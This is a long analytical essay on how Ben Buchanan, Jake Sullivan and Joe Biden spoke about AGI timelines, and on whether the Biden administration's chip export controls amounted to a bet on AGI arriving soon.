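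The intelligence agencies can formally state a collective judgment, and their confidence in it, in a national intelligence estimate. Speaking to Klein and ChinaTalk, Buchanan mentioned no such estimate of when AGI would arrive. He did praise several intelligence leaders who "got this": David Cohen at the CIA, and Avril Haines and Charles Luftig at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. By his account, they recognized that the agencies had to change how they understand and follow AI, as much as they had changed when spying moved into space during the Cold War. Cohen or Haines could believe that without expecting AGI by any particular year.

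Buchanan also described a less receptive attitude, which he said was common in the agencies and the Pentagon. People there would tell a visitor that of course they did AI, and had funded a lot of AI research in the 1980s. He noted that he had never worked in either place.

A few months after the podcast, he described the government's knowledge in terms that sit badly with its title. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, called AI a technology that the government is not inventing "and about which it knows worryingly little". He had told Klein something similar, that Washington by default lacks the insight into AI that it gets from technologies the Pentagon pays for. Officials can expect a technology to arrive soon and still understand it poorly. But "The Government Knows" is an odd summary of a man who thinks this. (The article also dates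 Collins's NSC post from 2023, so he joined earlier than his older biography suggested.)

### What he said later

Buchanan gave no new date for AGI in the *Foreign Affairs* article or to ChinaTalk. Buchanan and Collins wrote that officials would have to make large decisions under "exceptionally tight timelines" about a technology that was "rapidly progressing along an unpredictable path". They discussed the worst dangers conditionally, describing what the government would have to consider if a single user could cause a catastrophe or if AI automated away a large share of human work. Their most definite number was an Anthropic estimate that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. They warned that the build-out would stall without more electricity.

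The publisher's description of Buchanan's book with Collins is bolder, calling AI progress "so stunning and yet so predictable" and suggesting that what happens soon could settle matters for a generation. Perhaps the overall rate of progress has been predictable but its consequences have not. Publishers write these descriptions to sell books, so the article is a better guide to what Buchanan thinks.

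By then Buchanan was advising AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, as he disclosed both in the article and to ChinaTalk. This is a reason to be a bit more careful with what he said after leaving government, though it doesn't affect the forecast he formed there.

In the ChinaTalk interview, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan saw "no signs of AI progress slowing down" and thought it might be accelerating. His main example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he said had found a way to do matrix multiplication, a core operation in training AI, 23% better. He called this the best evidence so far of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It is limited evidence, because a faster calculation is only one small part of designing a new model. He still listed how good AI will get, and when, among the most important open questions.

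In the same conversation, the host, Jordan Schneider, argued that a country could have ten times as many data centers as its rival and still lose if the power went out or drones flew into them. He thought it foolhardy to bank everything on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Buchanan agreed, saying he "would never advise a nation to bank its entire future on superintelligence", but added that he would also never advise one to give up preeminence in AI.

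Besides doubt about the date, Buchanan had another reason for wanting a country to plan for more than the arrival of AGI. He said that Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War, and Germany worked out how to use it in the Second. He is "deathly afraid" that America will invent powerful AI and that other countries will be the ones to put it to military use. He did not retract anything he had told Klein. He could think it quite likely that something like AGI would exist by 2029, and still think that a country that had planned for nothing else would be in trouble even if that forecast was right.

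## Jake Sullivan's planning assumption

Jake Sullivan has been more guarded than Buchanan. From late 2024 onward, he repeatedly said that powerful AI might arrive within a few years and that the government had to be ready if it did. He didn't say how likely he thought it was to arrive that soon.

### The range of expert opinion

Sullivan gave his fullest account in office in his October 2024 speech at the National Defense University, which introduced the Memorandum. He said AI differed from earlier technologies in its speed, the uncertainty of its future, and the leading role of private companies. He illustrated the speed with protein folding. By 2018, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of effort. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. He asked his audience to imagine the same pace in nuclear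 physics, rocketry or stealth.

DeepMind's system shows how fast AI can change a field, but it was built for one problem, so it tells us little about when a general system might arrive. Sullivan said he had spent four years asking scientists, engineers, company heads and civil society groups what to expect next, and that the experts disagreed. Some thought the AI revolution had barely started, and that capabilities would keep growing exponentially and building on themselves, perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought AI had reached a plateau or soon would, or at least that progress would slow considerably. They still expected AI to matter, but thought that for the foreseeable future most of the work would be applying existing systems.

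Sullivan didn't say which group he found more convincing. The phrase "well within this decade" was his summary of what some experts believed, not his own prediction, and he followed it with "if they're right". He insisted that the government prepare for the whole range because he considered the degree of uncertainty "unprecedented".

Nobody can literally do that, because money is limited and some preparations interfere with others. But Sullivan had come to ask that the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster, and he could do so without deciding which group of experts was right, because both had given him a reason to. If AI keeps improving exponentially, an agency that is slow to adopt it falls further behind every year. If AI has reached a plateau, the advantage goes to whoever makes the best use of what already exists.

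Two months later, in New York, the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked Sullivan about the tensions between AI companies and the national interest, and what concerned him most for the next couple of years. According to the White House (2024) transcript, Sullivan talked about leaving room for start-ups, and about keeping the most advanced AI in the United States while spreading American technology abroad. He also said he was nervous about the supply of clean electricity. He did not suggest that AGI might arrive in those years. I wouldn't make much of the omission, because Bremmer had asked about companies, but an official who was convinced that AGI was two years away would have had a good opportunity to say so.

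### The last press briefing

On January 13, 2025, a week before Sullivan left office, a reporter asked him to name the greatest geopolitical threat to the United States. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2025), he mentioned China and Russia, then chose to answer "in a little bit of a different way". He said the most consequential thing happening in the world was the "scale, pace, and breathtaking speed" with which AI was going to transform it, and that AI would work either for the United States or against it.

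That afternoon the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) attributed its headline claim to Sullivan, but he hadn't quite said that. He had replaced "threat" with "consequential thing", which also covers opportunities, and the danger he then described was that China might determine the future of AI.

He had spent part of the same briefing defending the diffusion rule, and he told reporters he hoped the next administration would take up the challenge. His answer was mainly a public warning, but it was also a loose forecast, since he said AI would, rather than might, transform the world. "Breathtaking speed" is hard to reconcile with a plateau, so he was probably leaning toward the faster end of the range he had described in October. However, he gave no date and didn't mention AGI.

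### "A distinct possibility"

Sullivan was more direct in the summer of 2025, about a week after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, host Nathan Labenz asked him how "AGI-pilled" he was, slang for being convinced that AGI is coming soon.

Sullivan said people had to take very seriously the possibility of transformative AI "in the next couple of years". He said he had done so in office, and that officials had to make policy on the basis that it was "a distinct possibility". He did not think it was inevitable, or certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed about how many obstacles remained and how long they would take to overcome. He called his position a "planning assumption".

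In this answer, Sullivan denied only that powerful AI was certain by 2030, which he could have said whether he thought it 10% or 90% likely. "Distinct possibility" sounds weaker than Buchanan's "quite likely", and Sullivan may well have been the more doubtful of the two, but their statements don't contradict each other.

Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people, and had "shared it extremely broadly". He also phoned people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists told him it was totally credible, and others thought it less so. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, too late to influence anything Sullivan did in office. His reaction suggests that he still regarded the timing as an open question, and he wouldn't deny that the scenario could come true in 2027.

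Sullivan wanted the government to develop rules and tools it could use if necessary, and to decide later when to use them. He thought it was very hard to dictate detailed rules while nobody knew where the technology was going or when it would get there.

Sullivan sorted the effects of AI into security, economics, society and what he called existential questions, such as whether superintelligence would bring disaster or something like paradise. He found the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment". When Labenz said he probably worried about them more than Sullivan did, Sullivan replied that he took them seriously too, but felt less equipped to answer them than to deal with cyberattacks or lost jobs. He said that work on these nearer problems would build "muscles" for the larger ones.

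Labenz pointed out that this seems to depend on having enough time. If AI systems are going to start rapidly improving themselves in two years, a government can't spend those years practicing on easier problems. Sullivan replied that even if the country was heading for the AI 2027 scenario, concrete work on particular risks would leave it better prepared. That is true of some of the work, such as better defenses against hacking, which would help in almost any future. But better social insurance would do very little about an AI system that nobody could control.

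His priorities make more sense if he thought the fastest scenario was possible but not the most likely. Labenz got that impression too, and thought Sullivan put a bit less weight on short timelines than he did himself. But Sullivan also said that he thinks in "quite linear and concrete terms" and struggles with ideas such as recursive self-improvement. He may instead have put the existential questions last because he didn't know what to do about them, whatever he thought of the odds.

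### Later interviews and writing

Sullivan hasn't given a dated forecast since. ChinaTalk's summary of its interview with him later in 2025 lists crisis management, industrial policy, Taiwan, Ukraine and relations with China, but not when powerful AI might arrive.

In January 2026 he published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems in the government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that debates about AI often rest on hidden assumptions. The website Kritik Bakis (2026) reposted the essay, which is organized around three questions:

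- Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or reach limits for an extended period?
- Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate what others achieve?

With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman discuss what the United States should do in each. They tell policymakers to start by choosing the world they think most likely, but don't say which one they would choose themselves.

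In a February 2026 PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S*, the journalist Walter Isaacson began with the world in which superintelligence is achievable, catching up is hard and China is racing, and called it "maybe the most likely". Sullivan said that a lot of people, including the heads of major American AI companies, would say we live in this world, but he didn't say that he agreed.

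Isaacson later asked about robots and self-driving cars. Sullivan said that some experts expect language models to lead to these too, while others think developers need "world models", which represent physical surroundings. He said he was in no position to judge between brilliant people, and that the United States should "lay chips on both bets". He had handled the disagreement about timing similarly in 2024.

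Sullivan's emphasis on safety has changed more than his statements about timing. At the January 2025 briefing, he described the risks of AI as economic, military and social. That summer he added the existential questions but set them aside. By early 2026, he and Feldman were writing that in a race to superintelligence, the shared interest of China and the United States in keeping humans in control would "move center stage". He told PBS that he wanted an international institution to deal with dangers including AI systems going rogue.

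He went further at a Harvard forum in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that perhaps the most important race was "avoiding a race to the bottom" on safety. He didn't think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", but he expected some kind of diplomacy between the United States and China before this period ended.

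Perhaps he now thinks powerful AI is closer. Or perhaps he has simply had more time to study questions that he once found imponderable. (He had also worked on some of this in office. He told PBS that it took nearly a year to negotiate the agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.)

The number Sullivan gave at Harvard was for the American lead over China in AI, which he put at about six months. That lead would matter much less if AI progress doesn't lead to superintelligence, a question he leaves open. If it does, he and Feldman wrote, even a narrow lead could be decisive.

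### What a policy can show about a belief

Sullivan won't give odds, and they are difficult to infer from what the administration did. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose preparing for powerful AI means a loss of 1, being unprepared when it arrives means a loss of 50, and preparation prevents the whole loss of 50. If the probability of powerful AI is p, a government that does nothing has an expected loss of 50 × p. Preparing leads to a smaller expected loss whenever 50 × p is greater than 1, which is when p is above 2%.

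| Probability of powerful AI | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cost of preparing | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | Do nothing |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | Prepare |
| 80% | 40 | 1 | Prepare |

An official will prepare for powerful AI whether they think it is 10% or 80% likely. The policy alone is therefore evidence only that the official's estimate was above 2%.

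If preparing costs 30 instead of 1, it is worthwhile only if the probability of powerful AI is above 60%, so the first official will refuse and the second will go ahead. Their decisions are then quite good evidence of what they believe. But some measures are worthwhile even if powerful AI never arrives, so an official could support them while putting its probability at 0%. Protecting AI companies against foreign spies might be one, since the companies already have plenty of secrets worth stealing.

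A better test is whether a measure makes sense only if powerful AI is near. Sullivan and Feldman describe one that nearly meets this test, a "Manhattan Project 2.0" with public money, extraordinary coordination between government and industry, and the secrecy of a military program. They think the United States might have to consider it if superintelligence is achievable, catching up is hard and China is racing. If China isn't racing, they think the project would probably be unnecessary even if superintelligence is achievable. If a government started such a project, we could reasonably infer that its leaders considered superintelligence a serious near-term prospect.

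Most measures are harder to classify because people can support them for different reasons. In 2025 Trump announced deals to build large data centers in the Persian Gulf. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he supported selling chips to Gulf countries that met security standards, but wanted to limit the number. He said the United States had long depended on the Middle East for oil and shouldn't come to depend on it for computing power. Labenz suggested a different worry, that someone might use a giant data center in Saudi Arabia to set off recursive self-improvement outside American control. That worry is urgent only if AGI is coming soon, while Sullivan's reason doesn't depend on AGI at all. Either could lead an official to support a limit on chips, so we can't tell from that support alone which one persuaded them.

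Timing can also affect how valuable a measure is, even if the measure has some value on any timeline. Labenz thought that the chip controls on China would have some effect in the short term, but that if there was no AGI by 2030, China might by then be able to build its own chip industry. On that view, the controls are much more valuable to someone who expects AGI soon. Sullivan made a simpler argument that advanced chips help a country gain a military advantage, whether it uses them in a weapons system or to build extremely powerful AI, so the United States shouldn't hand them to its main competitor. He could hold that view with almost any timeline, although a short one would strengthen it. For measures like this, it is more useful to ask how much value they would lose if powerful AI took another twenty years than whether they would still have any.

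### When an assumption hardens into a forecast

People forget that planning assumptions are assumptions. Officials write plans for one scenario, agencies get money for it, and soon some people's jobs depend on that scenario being likely. High estimates of the potential loss can make this worse. If preparing costs 1 unit, raising the estimated loss from being unprepared from 50 to 5,000 lowers the probability above which preparing is worthwhile from 2% to 0.02%. A sufficiently frightening story can then justify almost any modest expense without anyone having to show that the story is likely.

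People outside government can also treat an official's precaution as a prediction. Sullivan and Feldman write that when senior officials call AI leadership a national priority, companies and investors expect favorable rules and closer cooperation, and that this affects how much risk they take. Investors may therefore put money behind an outcome that an official was only guarding against. Journalists can do something similar, as the Washington Examiner did when it turned Sullivan's reframed answer into a ranking of threats.

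Sullivan and Feldman suggest a sensible way to make officials less likely to treat a planning assumption as settled. They say policymakers should choose the world they think most likely, then ask which measures would work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if they had chosen wrongly. They also want intelligence agencies to track the pace of AI progress, how quickly rivals copy it, and changes in Chinese investment, and to revise the odds as they learn more.

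Sullivan showed traces of this approach while in office. In his October 2024 speech, he promised regular updates to the government's rules on AI risk because unforeseen capabilities might appear. He also told reporters that the diffusion rule came with a 120-day comment period so that the next administration wouldn't have to act immediately. But he and Feldman published their method a year after he left the White House, so it is better evidence of what he thinks officials should do than of what his staff did.

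The method also requires someone to write down the odds, and Sullivan hasn't published his. He could have made nearly all the same public statements even if his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by 2030 had risen from 20% in 2024 to 60% in 2026.

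## What President Biden said about the pace of AI

Sullivan never put a number of years on his own expectations, but President Biden did. From 2021 to 2024, Biden repeatedly told audiences that technology would change more in the next few years than it had in the last fifty, and the number of years he said this would take tended to get smaller. But he was talking about technology in general, and he didn't give a date for AGI in any of his main speeches on AI.

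### The speeches

Biden was making this comparison well before ChatGPT. In his *Address to Joint Session of Congress* on April 28, 2021, he predicted more technological change in the next 10 years than in the last 50, because "artificial intelligence and so much more" was changing so rapidly. He used the prediction to argue for the biggest increase in nondefense research spending on record. AI doesn't seem to have been foremost in his mind, since the technologies he listed as ones America had to dominate were batteries, biotechnology, computer chips and clean energy.

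Two years later, on May 4, 2023, Biden spoke about AI itself when he dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which Sullivan and Reed also attended. "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," he told them, according to SecurityWeek's *Biden, Harris Meet With CEOs About AI Risks*. He also said he hoped they could "educate us". The official White House summary (2023) contains neither remark, and refers instead to "current and potential risks" to safety, security, rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values.

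On June 20, Biden met a group of AI experts in San Francisco. He introduced the ten-year comparison with "As I've said before" and said he had "a lot to learn", according to the transcript, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

A month later, on July 21, the leaders of seven AI companies came to the White House to announce voluntary commitments on testing, security and the labeling of AI-generated content. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden shortened the period, saying the change would come "in the next 10 years, or even in the next few years", and called this "an astounding revelation to me". He had told Congress much the same thing in 2021, so perhaps the shorter period was what astonished him. He was fairly mild about the danger, saying that new technologies can threaten democracy but "don't have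 to".

That September, he told the UN General Assembly that people must govern AI and not let it govern them, according to Fox Business' *President Biden warns UN to 'make sure' AI does not ‘govern us’*.

Biden spoke most emphatically on October 30, 2023, when he signed his executive order on AI. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he predicted fifty years' worth of change in "the next 10, maybe the next 5 years", and added "that's a fact". He said AI would accelerate this change "at warp speed", and that he could think of no greater change in his life than the one AI potentially offered. He invoked the Defense Production Act, which he said the government uses "in the most urgent of moments", to make companies report on their largest systems.

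Most of the dangers he described that day were less dramatic than his language about the pace of AI. He mentioned hackers and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but spent longer on faked voices, invasions of privacy, discrimination in housing and hiring, and teenagers' overuse of social media, several of which were already happening.

Biden spoke to the UN General Assembly again on September 24, 2024. This time he gave the period as "the next 2 to 10 years" (*Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, 2024). He said AI would change how people live, work and fight wars, and he listed new pathogens, bioweapons, deepfakes and disinformation among its risks. He said there might be "no greater test of our leadership" in the years ahead than how governments dealt with AI. But he also said, "Nothing is certain about how AI will evolve or how it will be deployed".

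In January 2025 he dropped the comparison and talked more about American leadership. In a foreign policy speech to diplomats at the State Department on January 13, he urged the next administration to carry forward two issues, AI and clean energy (*Remarks by President Biden and Secretary of State Antony Blinken*, 2025). He said of AI that "we are in the lead and we must stay in the lead", and that the country must not send the industry offshore as it had with computer chips. He said AI could reshape economies, governments and "entire societies".

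But Biden reserved the phrase "single greatest existential threat to humanity" for climate change. On the same day, Sullivan told reporters that the most consequential thing happening in the world was how AI would transform it. The two statements are compatible, since something can be hugely consequential without being the greatest threat, but the president and his adviser emphasized different things.

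In his farewell address two days later, which Policy Magazine published as *‘I Want to Warn the Country’* (2025), Biden called AI "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time". At the 2023 signing he had said only "of our time". He said that nothing offered more profound possibilities and risks, and that without safeguards AI could threaten Americans' rights, privacy, work and security. He also said that America, not China, must lead its development. He gave no timeline for AI's progress.

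### Fifty years of change in how many?

If fifty years' worth of change happens in n years, technology is changing 50/n times as fast, on average, as it did over those fifty years. Biden said there would be more change than that, so the multiples below are minimums.

| When Biden spoke | Period he gave | Implied pace, compared with the last 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | 10 years | 5 times |
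| June 2023 | 10 years | 5 times |
| July 2023 | 10 years, or even a few | 5 times, or about 17 if "a few" means 3 |
| October 2023 | 10 years, maybe 5 | 5 times, maybe 10 |
| September 2024 | 2 to 10 years | 5 to 25 times |

The short end of the range moved a lot, but not steadily. It went from "a few years" in July 2023 to five that October. The long end was always ten years, which meant 2031 in 2021 and 2034 in 2024, while the earliest date came as near as 2026. If Biden had simply become convinced that everything would happen sooner, he should have brought both ends closer. Instead he widened the range, which looks more like growing uncertainty, or like speechwriters updating a favorite line to make it sound more urgent.

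Technological change also has no unit of measurement. The two years ended in September 2026, and even someone deeply impressed by what AI did in that time would struggle to show that it outweighed the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone combined. The comparison shows that Biden expected fast change, but not what he thought AI would be able to do.

Biden did not mention AGI in his July 2023 remarks, at the signing, at the UN in 2024 or in either of his January 2025 speeches. He came closest on June 1, 2023, in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy*. He told the cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office, and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning".

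Biden made this striking remark to a stadium full of new officers, but he was reporting other people's worry about something AI "can" do, and he gave no date. He had just named AI alongside 3D printing as technologies that could change the character of war. He then said there was "a lot to deal with" and moved on to the new B-21 bomber.

### What aides said shaped his view

On the morning of the October 2023 signing, the Associated Press described in detail how Biden had learned about AI. In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (2023), Boak and O'Brien quote Reed as saying that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed said the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, seen AI write bad poetry, and heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into a fake conversation.

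Scientists showed Biden more hopeful uses of AI. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist described how it could help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed how it could model extreme floods, now that climate change has made old records less reliable.

One weekend at Camp David, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Biden's worry seems to have predated the film. Reed's wording allows for that, and the film opened in July 2023, weeks after Biden had told the Air Force cadets about the worried scientists.

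According to Boak and O'Brien, the fake voices and images led Biden to prioritize labeling AI-generated material, and he wanted to stop scammers from phoning older Americans in the voice of a loved one. At the signing, Biden told the audience that he had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?"

This evidence is quite different from the scaling laws that persuaded Buchanan. Someone who hears a clone of their own voice learns that fraud is about to get easier, but little about whether a machine will be able to do most office work by 2029. Biden may have seen the scaling curves too, since Buchanan was one of the people who explained AI to him, but Reed didn't mention them.

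Biden made time for AI. By June 2023, top officials were meeting about it two or three times a week, according to Fortune (2023). Boak and O'Brien report that his science advisers discussed it at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more. In San Francisco, he told civil society advocates to take as long as they needed. The Thursday before he signed the executive order on AI, an Oval Office meeting about it that was scheduled for 30 minutes ran to 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the Israel-Hamas war and the election of a new House speaker. Because presidents have little spare time, the time he spent on AI is better evidence that he cared about it than the wording of his speeches.

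The same story supports Buchanan's statement that Biden wanted AI policy to move faster than government usually does. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled the president telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden wanted the government to move as fast as the technology, if not faster. Zients said this sixteen months before Buchanan's interview with Klein, so Buchanan didn't make up a flattering account later.

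Biden's desire to move quickly on AI doesn't necessarily mean he believed AGI was near. He thought the government had been late to deal with social media and that young Americans were suffering for it, a point he made to the AI companies in July 2023. Regret over that delay would be a good reason to respond quickly to chatbots, even if they never got any better.

### How much the speeches show

Staff normally help write a president's speeches, and each speech has a purpose. In 2021 Biden wanted research money from Congress. In 2023 he wanted companies to accept commitments and Congress to pass laws, and in 2024 he wanted other countries to agree on rules. Saying that change is coming fast supports all of these requests. Reed and Zients had a similar incentive, because on the day Biden signed his order they were portraying him as attentive.

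Biden habitually used some of his strongest phrases about AI for other subjects too. In October 2023 he said the country faced "a genuine inflection point in history", but he had used "inflection point" in 2021 about competition with China, and he used it again in January 2025 about the end of the post-Cold War period. At the Air Force Academy he said he got the phrase from a professor, who compared it to turning the wheel of a car at 60 miles an hour. The phrase is therefore very weak evidence of what he thought about AI in particular.

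Biden's remarks that sound least scripted are more useful, and they mostly show amazement. At the signing, he said that when he saw the Webb space telescope's work on his phone, he had wondered whether it was science fiction. He called voice cloning "mind-blowing", and he had admitted to the experts in San Francisco that he had a lot to learn. These remarks fit Reed's description of him as impressed and alarmed, but they don't sound as if he had a timeline for powerful AI in mind.

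The fifty-year comparison is worded as a forecast, and Biden stated it more flatly than Buchanan or Sullivan stated anything about timing. He said "that's a fact", while Buchanan called something close to AGI by January 2029 "quite likely". But Biden was predicting only a lot of technological change, which could include better batteries and new cancer drugs. When he discussed what AI itself might become, he usually talked about its potential, its risks and how little anyone knew. He told the UN that nothing was certain about how AI would evolve, and a month later Sullivan told the National Defense University to prepare for the entire range of possibilities.

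Biden's words are closer to Sullivan's planning assumption, but Sullivan told his audience that some experts thought AI had reached a plateau. Biden didn't raise that possibility in these speeches and seems to have taken rapid progress for granted.

Biden may have believed more than he said. A president who announces that machines may soon match human minds risks causing alarm or ridicule, so his staff would have had good reason to cut such a line. This explanation is weaker for the farewell address, because he faced no further election, chose the subjects himself, and told viewers that he wanted to warn the country. The danger he put first was the concentration of power in the hands of a few very rich people.

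## The criticism that policy was a bet on AGI

Biden left AGI out of his main speeches on AI, but several critics think it was the real reason for his administration's boldest AI policy, the controls on chip sales to China. They say officials expected AGI to be so powerful that the first country to build it would stay ahead permanently, and accepted major drawbacks to keep China from building it first.

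The best evidence comes from Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on geopolitics and technology, who interviewed former Biden officials for a 2025 article in WIRED. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes a passage in which Webster calls the controls a "high-stakes bet" that holding China back would be worth the lost exports and the damage to relations. Several of the officials told him that the bet also reflected a newer concern, because key officials thought AI was approaching one or more turning points that could give a country major military and economic advantages. Some thought a self-improving system or AGI "could be just over the technical horizon".

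The political scientist Henry Farrell, who writes Programmable Mutter, thinks the hope of a self-improving system was the most important part of the bet. Chip controls use up American leverage, because a country that can't buy American chips has a strong reason to make its own. That loss is trivial if the United States reaches AGI first and AGI can improve itself and speed up the rest of science. If AGI doesn't arrive, much of the rationale no longer holds. Farrell calls this part of the account "my surmise".

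His argument would explain why officials accepted such serious drawbacks. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Biden's staff spent two years preparing controls that they would have to force allies to follow and that might hurt some of America's most valuable companies.

The administration's public reasons also didn't fit the chips well. Helen Toner, the interim executive director of CSET, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the early messaging was about China's military and its human rights abuses. But drones carry small chips, very different from those in data centers, and surveillance by image or speech recognition doesn't need a gigantic cluster. Preventing China from building very advanced AI was the goal that "actually makes sense" to her. A critic could reasonably suspect that this had been the goal from the start.

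Officials seem to have been blunter in private. Two days before Biden left office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every background conversation with his "high command" had come back to China. It said the officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs but had calculated every move to keep China from winning on AI, and it paraphrased them as saying that "nothing else matters."

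That sentence is the reporters' paraphrase, and it concerns AI in general. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article on industry influence, repeats it without the word "basically" and uses it to support the claim that officials saw a race to AGI. Webster was more careful, writing that the concern was "also" behind the bet and that "some" officials thought AGI "could" be near. He describes a planning assumption held by part of the team, which is not enough to support Farrell's argument.

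The critics also have fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. Transformer relies on Webster and Axios for much of what it reports about officials. Farrell first described the outlook based on informal conversations with people he knew in Washington, and later treated Webster's interviews as confirmation. Some people may have talked to both Farrell and Webster.

### Farrell's four claims

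In January 2025 Farrell reduced the outlook to four claims: that competition between the United States and China matters above all else, that AGI is very near, that whoever builds it first will probably win, and that America's big advantage is its control over the chips needed to train powerful AI. He named Sullivan as a believer, along with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Sullivan and Buchanan have said enough in public to test whether they held these views.

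| Farrell's claim | Sullivan | Buchanan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition with China is everything | No, but it is intense and will last | No, but he wanted to be more aggressive |
| AGI is near | A "distinct possibility" | Something like it "quite likely" by January 2029 |
| The first to reach AGI will probably win | Wants to be first, but expects no final winner | Being first isn't enough |
| Chips are the chokepoint | Yes | Yes |

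Farrell is right that both men wanted to deny China the most advanced chips and thought this would help the United States stay ahead. But the chokepoint idea predates their time in office. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan credits the first Trump administration with pioneering it, by blocking China's access to the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes and that are used to produce the most advanced chips. He says his team then took the approach forward. So a government could evidently choose this strategy without Biden's advisers or their expectations about AI.

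"Everything" is too strong for Sullivan's view of China. When Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution asked him what Americans had to fear from China, he gave four examples:

- subsidized exports that could hollow out American industry
- pressure on foreigners' speech, as when Beijing turned on the NBA in 2019 over a Houston Rockets manager's comment about Hong Kong
- malware that Chinese hackers had planted in American infrastructure
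- the largest peacetime military buildup "probably in all of human history"

None of these has much to do with AGI. Sullivan also opposed cutting economic ties with China or trying to change its government, and his team had opened talks with Beijing on AI risk. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a core purpose of government is to manage unlikely disasters that nobody else has an incentive to deal with, and gave bioterrorism and cyberattacks as examples in AI. Both men may have sounded more single-minded in private, as Axios' account of the wider team suggests.

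Buchanan's views on how near AGI was are close to Farrell's description, and Sullivan's are less so. Farrell could cite Sullivan's phone interview with Axios, which summarized his message as a warning that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe. But the dangers Sullivan named in his own words were the spread of lethal weapons, lost jobs and "an avalanche of misinformation", all of which AI could cause without being AGI. He added that he was not "an AI doomer".

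Farrell's argument depends most on the claim that the first to reach AGI will win, but that claim fits these two officials least well. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, a critic of the idea, explains it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The reasoning is that the first country's AGI would improve itself at machine speed while rivals still depended on human programmers, and the gap would soon become too wide to close.

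Buchanan nearly contradicts this. He told ChinaTalk that competition with China has three parts: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. He also feared that other countries would make better military use of American AI, which implies that the United States could build the best models and still fall behind. Someone who expected the first AGI to settle the contest would have much less reason to worry about how fast the Pentagon adopts software.

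Sullivan did tell Labenz that he wanted the United States to win the race to powerful AI. But in the same interview, he said to presume "there's not going to be an end state" in which one side simply wins. When Labenz asked whether both countries should stop seeking strategic dominance, Sullivan preferred to leave the matter ambiguous and conceded that this would sound "a little evasive". So he may have taken the possibility of a decisive lead more seriously than he let on. But if self-improving AI was the main reason for the bet, he backed it because of an idea he admits he struggles with.

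Some of his staff may have found it much easier. Both men also spoke after leaving office, when they knew how critics described them. Still, Farrell named Sullivan, and Sullivan's own statements support about half of what Farrell attributes to him.

### Whether the chip controls needed AGI

Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Buchanan whether the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, had been about AGI from the start. Buchanan said it was "not an AGI-focused policy at all". He was less absolute about the export controls, saying that they "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". His team had justified those controls by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking.

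Buchanan defended the policy's merits but didn't deny that some people had AGI in mind. A policy can make sense without AGI even if some of its supporters want it because of AGI. His answer is therefore compatible with what Webster's sources said, but it contradicts the stronger criticism that the controls were pointless unless AGI was coming.

Buchanan gave better grounds than the ones Toner criticized. Simulating nuclear weapons and breaking codes take large amounts of computing power, so Toner's point about drones doesn't apply to them. Sullivan had an answer to the related complaint that most Chinese buyers want chips for peaceful purposes. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese technology companies have deep ties to the military, and that this leaves no meaningful way to sell them chips for one purpose and forbid another.

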